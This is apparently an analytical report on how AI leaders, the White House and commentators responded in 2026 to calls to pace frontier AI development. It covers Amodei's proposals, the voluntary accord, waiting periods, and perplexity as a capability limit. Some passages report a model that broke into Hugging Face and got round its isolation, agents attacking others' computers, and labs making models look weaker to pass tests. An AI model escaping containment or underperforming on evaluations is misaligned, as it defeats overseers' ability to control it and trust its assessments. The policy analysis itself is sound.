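Musk replied only "Dario is right", with a link to the essay. His reply is hard to interpret because he had recently described a different plan. In the Associated Press report *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Huamani (2026) recalled an interview that summer in which Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model should be released. He preferred to give competitors a week or two to review each new model. Amodei wants governments to require independent evaluators at every frontier lab. Musk probably agrees with Amodei about the danger, since he has warned of it for years, but his reply is poor evidence that he supports Amodei's plan.

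*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) printed all four sentences of Altman's reply. After the sentence in the table, Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He called the commitment to embedded evaluators "a great idea, and we will do the same", and promised more news soon. He agreed that the frontier needed pacing, but did not say what OpenAI would do more slowly.

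Over the next few days, Altman wrote more specifically on X that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. On this account, a lab slows down because it spends time and computing power on safety. Amodei wants that too, but he also wants labs to agree on limits to the rate of progress. ABC News reported that Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei, since a lab can do its own safety work without an exemption. But a lawmaker who listened only to Altman would see less reason to pass an exemption quickly.

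Other evidence suggests that OpenAI was willing to bear some of the cost. According to Berkowitz, Altman told Fortune in an interview released that Saturday that the company had too much safety work to do to go public in 2026. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards. Postponing a share sale does not slow research, and the company may have had other reasons for doing so, but delaying a model costs money immediately.

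OpenAI had published its own position a few days before Amodei's essay, in a post by Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. Huamani quoted the post at length. Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements, including independent assessment, incident reporting and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. He said OpenAI would work with other labs with or without government support, and would promote international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

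Lehane went further than Amodei by using the word "stop", since Amodei had ruled out a halt. His post is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's June blueprint, under which no American agency could block a model's release. The company may have changed its mind after July, or it may think governments should be able to slow the whole industry in an emergency but leave decisions about individual models to the developers. Lehane's post, as Huamani reported it, is consistent with either explanation.

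Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment". In July he had proposed a standards body that could have coordinated a slowdown among the labs, but someone who read only this quote would take him for the most hesitant of the four. Since he no longer ran Google DeepMind, his post was weak evidence of what Google would do.

Berkowitz was therefore right about Altman and reasonably fair to Hassabis, but assumed too much about Musk and Google. The report's closing line, that the moguls had "vowed to limit themselves", overstated all of the replies. But Berkowitz gave the time and wording of each reply, and told readers to wait and see whether the leaders agreed on what "slow" meant. A careful reader could have used the rest of the article to correct its opening sentence.

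### Zuckerberg and the other dissenters

Berkowitz did not count Meta among the four largest labs. By 16 September Zuckerberg had replied on X. According to Huamani, he argued that AI companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, so each lab has the "responsibility and incentive to move at the pace required" for safe training and can take its own measures to do so. He concluded that labs do not need to coordinate.

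Zuckerberg objected to labs setting the pace together. He did not say that they should always go as fast as they can, and his own argument would require Meta to take another six months for safety work if a model needed it. The disagreement matters for policy because a lawmaker who followed Amodei would grant an antitrust waiver and require embedded evaluators, while one who followed Zuckerberg would do neither.

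OpenAI's conduct that summer gives Zuckerberg some support. It stopped training the model involved in the July attack and delayed Astra without a law or an agreement between labs. Antitrust law also stops a few dominant companies from deciding together how quickly to improve their products, for good reason. But OpenAI had the same liability and incentives before the attack, and they did not prevent it. The petition's signatories, who included Meta AI's own chief scientist, wrote that every company was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The two sides disagree mainly about whether a lab's fear of causing harm is stronger than its fear of falling behind. It probably is after a public scare, but it would need to be stronger beforehand.

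Jensen Huang of Nvidia went further than Zuckerberg and said, "we don’t need any new laws". He thinks a company should wait to release a product until it is confident the market will appreciate it. That works for faults that annoy customers but works badly for an agent that attacks someone else's computers, because the customer may still be satisfied. Parekh (2026) sided with Huang in the newsletter *‘All Together Now’ in AI* and dated his dissent to two days before the essay.

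Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the idea of embedded evaluators, but wrote that the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". He wanted other countries and universities to take part. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. The dare was a fair test of their sincerity, although Amodei had already given his reason for not slowing down alone.

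The state-backed Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial left out Amodei's offer of limits on both sides, but it identified a difficulty in his plan. Amodei wanted China to cooperate on safety while democracies paced themselves to stay ahead of it. The more openly the second step protects an American lead, the harder the third may be to negotiate.

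Some critics thought that Amodei had asked for too little. The Swedish statistician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, repeated a comparison from his first reaction in September. The labs are like a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. Slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 will not save him, so he has to stop. Amodei would presumably answer that the labs can find the edge if they have time to look, because researchers learn so much from current models about what goes wrong. Slowing down may be enough if that research takes a year or two, but if it takes decades, Häggström is right that the labs have to stop.

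Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported that some lawmakers wanted more than pacing, including liability laws and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a forced pause. So for a member of Congress, "slow down" could mean at least three different votes: a waiver letting companies coordinate, a law requiring evaluators, or a ban.

### "Slow", "pace" and "pause" in the reports

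Reporters who wrote that Amodei wanted to slow AI down were using his own word. He had written that labs must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of models. He also told CBS News that AI's exponential growth was a "warning sign that we need to slow down", and CBS News based its headline on the remark, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a warning* (2026). *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) therefore described Amodei fairly in its headline. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), was better because it added that he wanted to let safety measures catch up.

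Smaller changes of wording were more misleading. Gibson wrote that Amodei wanted companies to "slow their rollout" of powerful tools. Rollout is the release of products to the public, but Amodei was writing about how fast labs improve their models. A lab could delay every release by a year and still use its newest model internally to build the next one, which was the first danger Amodei listed. Gibson did reprint the whole essay underneath, so readers could check.

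The headline on Constantin's article reported that Altman backed the call to slow down "and says OpenAI will do the same". Altman had written "we will do the same" about evaluators, as the article's first paragraph makes clear, but someone who saw only the headline would think OpenAI had promised to slow down.

After Anthropic's June paper, Scientific American wrote that the company had "called for the brakes", which could mean slowing down or stopping. Favaro and Clark had proposed that the world build brakes, and said when Anthropic would expect to use them. In July, Semafor wrote that the employees' petition called for regulation, and presented the petition as one side of a dispute over "whether AI progress ought to slow". The signatories had asked for research and tools, which someone could want without wanting to slow down yet.

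The clearest error was The Next Web's July report that Amodei had urged a coordinated pause. His June essay on policy did not urge one, so the report was probably based on *When AI builds itself*, a paper by Favaro and Clark. Amodei is not among the colleagues they thanked for feedback. They supported having the option of a pause but did not call for one, and they expected Anthropic to join a pause only if its rivals verifiably did too. When Amodei made his own call to slow down in September, he ruled out halting model training.

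Anthropic is partly responsible for the confusion. Favaro and Clark wrote "slow or temporarily pause", and in June they were more open to a pause than Amodei was in September. In his essay, Amodei wrote that "pausing or slowing" made little sense in 2023 but that the picture was now "totally different". A hurried reader could easily conclude that he now supported a pause, although he had ruled out a halt a few paragraphs earlier. In November he explicitly rejected a pause, which left less room for doubt. Lifland (2026) quoted that rejection in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

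The better coverage soon stopped presenting the labs as unanimous. Two days after the essay, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called their agreement rare but listed the three steps accurately and warned that other forces were pushing for acceleration. On 16 September, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026), published by Semafor, described a growing rift in the industry. The Associated Press published two stories that day, one about "rare agreement" and the other about divisions. Both were accurate, because most of the leaders agreed that AI was moving too fast but disagreed about what to do.

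Huamani's story on the divisions was the most useful report of the week. It gave most of the leaders their own section and quoted them, so it included both Musk's preference for peer review and Zuckerberg's objection to coordination. A reader could have worked out most of the table above from it.

### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere and that his ideas sounded good in the abstract, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf expected it to revise any proposal that got in its way.

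Karpf concentrated on the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can punish the bank. An evaluator whom Anthropic has invited in has no such power. Karpf also saw a problem with pay, because Anthropic had advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn will eventually apply to join the company, and that if Anthropic's own backers pay them more, they will not be independent. He thought they would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

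Karpf overstated the case when he wrote that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and Anthropic's June framework suggested independent funding and some random assignment. If Congress adopted those ideas, a lab could not choose its evaluators or dismiss them over an unwelcome report. The right to publish also has some value before any law exists, because investors and rival labs would notice if Anthropic suddenly ended the arrangement. But in September the evaluators had no legal backing, and Karpf's criticism was accurate for as long as that lasted.

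Karpf's objection is harder to answer on the second step. Evaluators can check whether a lab is keeping to a limit, but someone has to choose the limit. According to Constantin, Amodei wrote that governments need not take part in the labs' safety talks and would only have to permit them. A handful of competitors would then decide how fast AI should advance, and the public would have no say. Amodei also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". A law could provide for that by requiring a public agency's approval for any limit the labs agreed on, and by having evaluators report to that agency as well as to the company.

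## The White House accord of 29 September 2026

Seventeen days after Amodei asked the labs to slow down, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. Nothing in it requires a lab to slow down. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump claimed there was "a lot of commonality" among the companies' leaders.

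The accord's title can mislead readers about its subject. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) therefore told readers of *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not AI far more capable than people.

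### The order of 2 June

The administration had taken its position before most of the summer's proposals appeared. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar policy. He had worried that the earlier policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

The full text is in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies. It gave officials 60 days to set up a procedure with three parts:

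1. The government tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, using classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

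The order adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Associated Press correctly reported that participation was voluntary, but wrote that the government would vet models for up to a month before "their public release". Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which could be some time before the public gets it.

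Outsiders could not see what the labs had agreed to. In a letter posted by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework officials had drawn up under the order. The groups objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to frontier models.

Hassabis's July plan began in much the same way, with labs voluntarily sharing models up to 30 days before release. The White House was reportedly interested in his idea for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. But in the plan's second stage, a model would have to pass the body's tests before anyone could sell it in the United States, which is a form of preclearance. Trump's executive order made clear that he was not asking for preclearance, though Congress could still require it.

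### What the companies signed

The accord is a page of text and a page of signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it says companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls:

1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep the model from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
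2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

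Two of the five leaders in this report are not on that list. Hassabis no longer ran Google DeepMind, and Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Their companies are committed, but the signatures are weak evidence of what either man thought of the terms.

Some reporters described the four layers as recommendations and others as commitments. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) said that the accord "urges" developers to adopt them, while Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the companies had "committed" to them. Both descriptions have a basis in the accord, which says what companies "should" do but also commits the signatories to doing it whether or not a law follows.

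The accord sets no deadlines or penalties, and nobody outside a company can use it to stop a release. In the earlier example, a lab's model fails a biological weapons test two weeks before launch. Under the accord, the internal team and the outside auditor would report the fault, and the board committee should see that the company fixes it. But the company could launch first and fix the fault later without clearly breaking its promise.

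A committee of Meta's directors could refuse to approve a launch that Zuckerberg wanted, but he holds a majority of the shareholder votes and could replace them at the next board election.

Deutscher noted that several of the practices were not new to the companies. OpenAI already had a mechanism to isolate the model that broke into Hugging Face in July, but the model got round it. The outside auditor is the most valuable of the four layers because a company's own staff may not notice that a control has failed, or may be reluctant to say so. Mascellino and Open Magazine describe the layers in detail, but neither mentions a right for the auditor to publish its findings.

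### What each leader had asked for

| | Requests before the accord | What the accord includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei** | Mandatory outside testing, power to block dangerous models, embedded evaluators, limits on the rate of progress | An outside auditor or evaluator | Any legal duty, embedded access, limits on pace, the antitrust waiver he wanted for the labs |
| **Altman** | Mandatory federal evaluation with no power to block a release; an international forum | An outside auditor; no power to block | The federal evaluation and the forum |
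| **Hassabis** | A standards body, voluntary at first and mandatory later | Voluntary measures; regular meetings on standards | The body, its tests and the mandatory stage |
| **Zuckerberg** | Each lab responsible for its own safety, with board oversight and no coordinated pace | Nearly all of this | Early government access to unfinished models |
| **Musk** | A week or two for competitors to review each new model | Meetings with competitors | The reviews |

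Zuckerberg got most of what he wanted from the accord. Deutscher quoted its line that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to Zuckerberg's September argument that each lab should look after its own safety. The fourth layer also resembles his August promise that Meta's independent board would check each model release against safety criteria.

Zuckerberg may have supplied some of this himself. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported that he began thinking about what became the accord during a state dinner the week before. Gold attributed this to one unnamed source, who may have wanted Zuckerberg to get the credit. The text is consistent with that account, but also with White House staff having written a mild document that Zuckerberg liked.

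The accord does require an outside auditor, which is more than Zuckerberg had offered earlier in September. That was a gain for Amodei. On 12 September only he and Altman had promised to let outsiders in, and now Meta, Google and xAI had also promised some form of outside check. The accord still falls far short of the embedded evaluators Amodei wanted, because an auditor who visits once a year would satisfy it.

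Amodei can sound like an enthusiast or a sceptic, depending on which of his remarks from that day is quoted. Open Magazine quoted him as saying that if the companies worked with the president, "we can win safely". According to Basu, he also stressed to reporters that the accord was only "a start". Someone could sincerely say both, but a reader who saw only the first would not know that he wanted more. Basu's report made clear how Amodei's view of the accord as a first step differed from that of Trump's adviser David Sacks, who wrote as if the job were finished, posting that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

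The accord was a mixed result for Altman. Like OpenAI's June blueprint, it gives nobody the power to block a release, but it lacks the blueprint's mandatory government evaluation. Altman's promise of embedded evaluators at OpenAI went further than the accord did.

The accord also did not address the summer's argument over open-weight models, whether federal rules should replace state ones, or China. Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). That made the third step of Amodei's plan unlikely.

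### Whether the leaders' differences made the accord weak

The accord may have been weak because the leaders could not agree on anything stronger. Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated pace and Huang had said that no new laws were needed, so a document that both would sign was unlikely to include a coordinated pace or new laws. None of the signatories had much reason to refuse the accord's four layers.

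The leaders who had published plans for regulation agreed on more than the accord contains. Amodei and OpenAI both wanted a law requiring outside evaluation of the most capable models, and Hassabis wanted tests to become mandatory once they had proved effective. Using only what those three agreed on, the White House could have asked Congress for compulsory testing, phased in gradually and with no power to block a release. Their disagreement over who could block a model therefore does not explain why the accord is voluntary. Only the objections of Zuckerberg and Huang could explain that, and the White House did not need their consent to propose a law.

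The dates also count against this explanation. Trump's order disclaimed mandatory licensing eight days before Amodei published his June essay and more than a month before Hassabis published his plan. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, lists earlier steps in the same direction, including the removal of the Biden administration's AI policies and the December 2025 order against state AI laws. By 1 July the administration had also proposed a framework for federal legislation that would override state laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). That would rule out a new agency like the FAA, though perhaps not a private body like FINRA.

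Officials' remarks at the signing are consistent with this record. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump said the companies should police themselves, Mascellino reported. He argued that their leaders had so much in common that they could be trusted to govern themselves. Neither man was reported to have argued that the leaders had failed to agree.

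The companies may still have helped shape the administration's view, since in 2025 OpenAI and Google had asked it to override state rules and Altman had spoken in the Senate against an approval process. But they were lobbying against particular rules, and the effect would have been much the same if every lab had joined them.

The administration was willing to use its power over the labs. In June it had made Anthropic cut off foreign users from its newest models, and it had tried to shut the company out of defence work after the dispute over military use. It seems to have objected to general rules more than to government control. Such rules would have restricted the labs, but the labs would also have known in advance what the government could demand.

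According to Deutscher, Trump told reporters that the White House was considering a ten-person AI safety committee and that he would name an "AI czar" by the end of the week. By 4 October he had announced a new "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that Trump saw AI mainly as a matter of national security.

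The administration's opposition to binding rules therefore better explains why the accord is voluntary. The leaders' differences probably did more to determine which voluntary measures it included. If all five had jointly asked for the same law, Trump would have found it harder to refuse, but his record gives little reason to think he would have agreed.

### Congress after the accord

Congress could have acted without the White House taking the lead. The day after the signing, Newsweek reported that competition with China was producing an unusually broad consensus in Congress about AI legislation, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of that day's Newsweek coverage. The summary does not specify which legislation, and members who want to beat China might agree on chip exports or research money but still disagree about safety tests.

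In September, lawmakers' ideas on safety ranged from liability laws to a forced pause. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking Congress to make safety rules binding on every lab.

Congress could base a more modest bill on the accord, which says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Open Magazine reported this as meaning that the White House "considers" doing so, which is hard to reconcile with what Vance and Trump said that day. But a legislator could take up the suggestion without settling whether an agency should be able to block a model. She could require every frontier developer to have the four layers by a set date and make the auditor's findings public. The six companies had already promised the layers, so they could hardly object to anything except the deadline, the publication of the findings or the idea of a law.

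## What should be limited: the statements of 30 November 2026

The White House accord set no limit on how fast a lab could work or how capable its models could become. On 30 November, two months after the signing, Amodei outlined a law that would slow the use of AI to build better AI. Hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always control AI, and Hassabis endorsed the call. Someone who heard about all three proposals at once could easily mistake them for one.

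### Amodei's five principles

In September Amodei had asked labs to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* Amodei turned to what Congress should require of them. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reprinted much of the proposal in a critical reply. It has five principles:

1. Risk assessment. A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and publishes serious incidents involving the model.
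2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company takes them in and lets them check whether its safety practices are adequate and work as described.
4. A speed limit. A lab waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could make the wait much longer.
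5. Pacing the frontier. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Lifland would rather cap the computing power that labs spend on AI research.

Under the November proposal, the government could block a commercial release, a training run or a lab's internal use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Anthropic's June framework had left open whether a lab could keep using a model that had failed a test, but under this proposal the government could stop it. Amodei asked for a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but expects judgements to be disputed under any procedure, because the science of assessing these risks is still too weak to settle them.

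Amodei also hardened his position on state laws. In June, Anthropic was willing to let a strong enough federal law replace some of them. He now wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### How much a waiting period would slow a lab

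The speed limit is the newest of the five ideas. Amodei described recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end, labs have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, which he called "full RSI", a model builds its successor, which builds the next, and no person intervenes or understands what is happening. Banning the whole spectrum would ban ordinary programming, so he proposed a delay instead. He compared it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

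Suppose a lab finishes a better model on 1 March. With a 60-day wait, its researchers could not use that model to develop the next one until 30 April. Until then, they could keep working with the previous model, which may be only slightly worse. This is why Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the rule would delay superintelligence by only about four months. Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

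These estimates are not independent, since both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. They also assume a stricter rule than the law might impose. Lifland's figures apply the wait to every small improvement, but Amodei's rule covers only a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two". To gain that much, an agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably or rely on the fifth principle.

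Anthropic had meanwhile begun working with embedded evaluators. It also promised to try a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Under Lifland's model, the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the company's other research would continue. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up for every new model, delaying the automation of AI research by about two weeks.

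Anthropic could reasonably ask for a longer wait in law than it accepts on its own, since a law would delay its rivals too. Neither step seemed to alarm investors. Parekh, citing Reuters, noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% that morning, though one morning's trading is little evidence of what the delay will cost.

### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei gave three reasons for continuing to build AI: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He wrote that the risks could become "very small" with the right choices.

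Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far more than America's lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. The plan's weakness is that China might use the pause to catch up instead of negotiating.

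### Altman and Brockman's limit

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman did not ask anyone to stop building. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and wrote that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. They proposed two principles for shared standards:

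1. "There should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", in the wording that Downes quoted. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow.
2. A lab that wants to pass the next capability threshold must first show that its safeguards are sufficient.

The first principle is the more unusual, because most safety plans treat a powerful model as acceptable once its developer has shown that it does what people want. Altman and Brockman argued that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A government that relied on such a system for every decision might be well served yet have no way to tell whether the system's advice was good.

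Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair if the labs decide for themselves when a limit may rise, but too harsh if someone independent decides, because a temporary limit still binds while it lasts. As Constantin noted, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be. They wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but did not propose how.

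### Whether perplexity could carry a legal limit

Altman and Brockman proposed measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. They called it their "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a better predictor on a very large body of data.

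A model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. Its perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the pieces that really came next. For a passage of N pieces:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the three words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, so it is 4. This means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities and so gets a lower score, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A legal limit on intelligence would therefore set a minimum perplexity.

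Perplexity has two advantages over the computing thresholds in earlier bills. First, developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing power, and a fixed computing threshold misses those gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that a member of METR for this reason thought perplexity "directionally much better than just compute", though not clearly the right measure for pacing. Second, the score tends to improve smoothly during pretraining, so a lab could predict when a training run would reach a limit and stop it before then.

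Comparing models from different labs is harder, because they divide text into pieces of different lengths. Two models might predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, so that either could compress it to 1,000 bits. If one divides the passage into 250 pieces, it averages 4 bits per piece and has a perplexity of 2⁴, or 16. If the other divides it into 200 pieces, it averages 5 bits per piece and has a perplexity of 32. A regulator who compared 16 with 32 would think the first model much better. She could avoid this mistake by comparing bits per character, which is 1 for both.

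She would also have to choose the test passages and keep them secret. Labs usually want their models to look capable, but a lab near a legal limit would want its model to look worse, so it could submit an unfinished version or leave material like the test passages out of the training data. Outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published, because it tested its models on internal code. An embedded evaluator who ran the test on the finished model could prevent most of this.

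Gains made after pretraining are a more serious problem for a perplexity limit. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Perplexity also misses what many copies of a model can do together, so a lab could stay below the limit and still gain a great deal by running ten thousand copies. On a podcast released on 6 December, Altman described swarms of agents working on one problem as a new, additional dimension of scaling, according to a Chinese version of the interview by AGI 2050.

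The score also doesn't measure how a model compares with people, which the first principle would limit. Language models became better than people at guessing the next word long before they could do most jobs, so no point on the scale corresponds to human ability.

A law could therefore use perplexity to trigger closer inspection, but not as the limit itself. It might require a review when a model's score passed a certain point, and the reviewers could then examine what the whole system can do. Altman and Brockman seem to have something similar in mind. They wanted other evaluations alongside perplexity, and they wanted the first threshold to test whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

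### What Hassabis endorsed

Burnham made his call to a parliamentary committee in London. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wanted countries to rally behind "a core principle" that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that he hoped for an agreement in 2027, when Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies.

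His statement also said that control would require that people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, that developers disclose the risks they find, and that independent experts can test the most powerful models. Governments and developers would also have to keep the most dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. This list comes from a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI或逼近自我进化临界点，英国首相划出红线，谷歌DeepMind CEO表态支持* (2026), which also describes Hassabis's response in more detail than VandeHei and Allen did.

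Hassabis reposted the statement on X. He added that as AI development speeds up, human oversight and evolving standards for safety and security are essential to managing the risks and getting the benefits. He said he looked forward to working with governments on the right balance between the two.

He was endorsing human oversight and standards that change over time. He neither asked for nor ruled out a waiting period, a cap on capability or a power to block models. His July plan, which includes tests before release and a provision for a coordinated slowdown, remains a much better guide to what he would put in a law.

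### Speed, capability and control

The three statements differ on the main thing to limit. Amodei would limit how fast AI improves AI. Altman and Brockman would limit how capable a model may become compared with people, and Burnham would limit how much control people may hand over.

Suppose a lab has spent four years building a model that is far better than any person at science, law and strategy. The lab waited 90 days before using each version to develop the next, and evaluators worked inside the lab throughout. Every test indicates that the model is well aligned, and people can see what it is doing and switch it off.

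Amodei's plan would probably permit this model, because the lab has gone slowly enough, the tests have found no unacceptable risk, and none of his five principles sets a final limit on intelligence. Burnham's principle would permit it too, as long as people kept the power to overrule it and had not come to depend on it so much that they would never use that power.

Altman and Brockman might not permit even a well-aligned model that was developed slowly, if it exceeded the current limit relative to people. The lab could argue that its excellent monitoring justifies a higher limit, but Altman and Brockman did not say whether better safety methods alone could raise the limit or whether people's abilities would also have to grow. If safety methods are enough, their plan is close to Amodei's. If people's abilities must grow too, the lab would have to wait for that to happen, however good its safety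 methods were.

Two other cases show what each plan would miss:

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman | Burnham's call, which Hassabis endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main limit** | Speed | Capability relative to people | Handover of control |
| **A model far beyond people, aligned and built slowly** | Yes, if it passes the tests | Not until the limit rises | Yes, if people can step in |
| **A weaker model that its predecessor helped build within a week** | No, because of the wait | Yes, if it is below the next threshold | Yes, if people still direct the work |
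| **A modest model that runs a power grid and cannot be overruled** | Only if risk tests find no serious danger | Yes, if it is below the next threshold | No |

The answers depend on reading each proposal by itself, and none of the leaders has said that his limit is the only one he wants. Amodei's fifth principle uses capability thresholds, much as Altman and Brockman's second does. Burnham warned about AI that improves itself with little human instruction, which Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow. On the December podcast, Altman said he was not confident that things would go well if people let AI improve itself without limit now. He might well accept a limit on speed as well as the one he proposed.

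If the first model's plans were too complicated for anyone to check, all the proposals would probably count against it. The model would fail Altman and Brockman's monitoring test, and it would not meet Burnham's requirement that people be able to tell when it has gone wrong. An agency following Amodei's plan would have good reason to block it.

The remaining difference is about safety priorities. Amodei's main worry is that models will improve faster than researchers can make them safe, so he wants to give them more time. Altman and Brockman also worry that people could lose their say over the future to an AI that works exactly as intended. More time for safety research would not address that worry, so a lawmaker who shared it would want a ceiling as well as a waiting period. Hassabis's post is so general that a supporter of Amodei's limit, Altman's, or both could have written it.

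### The division behind OpenAI's essay

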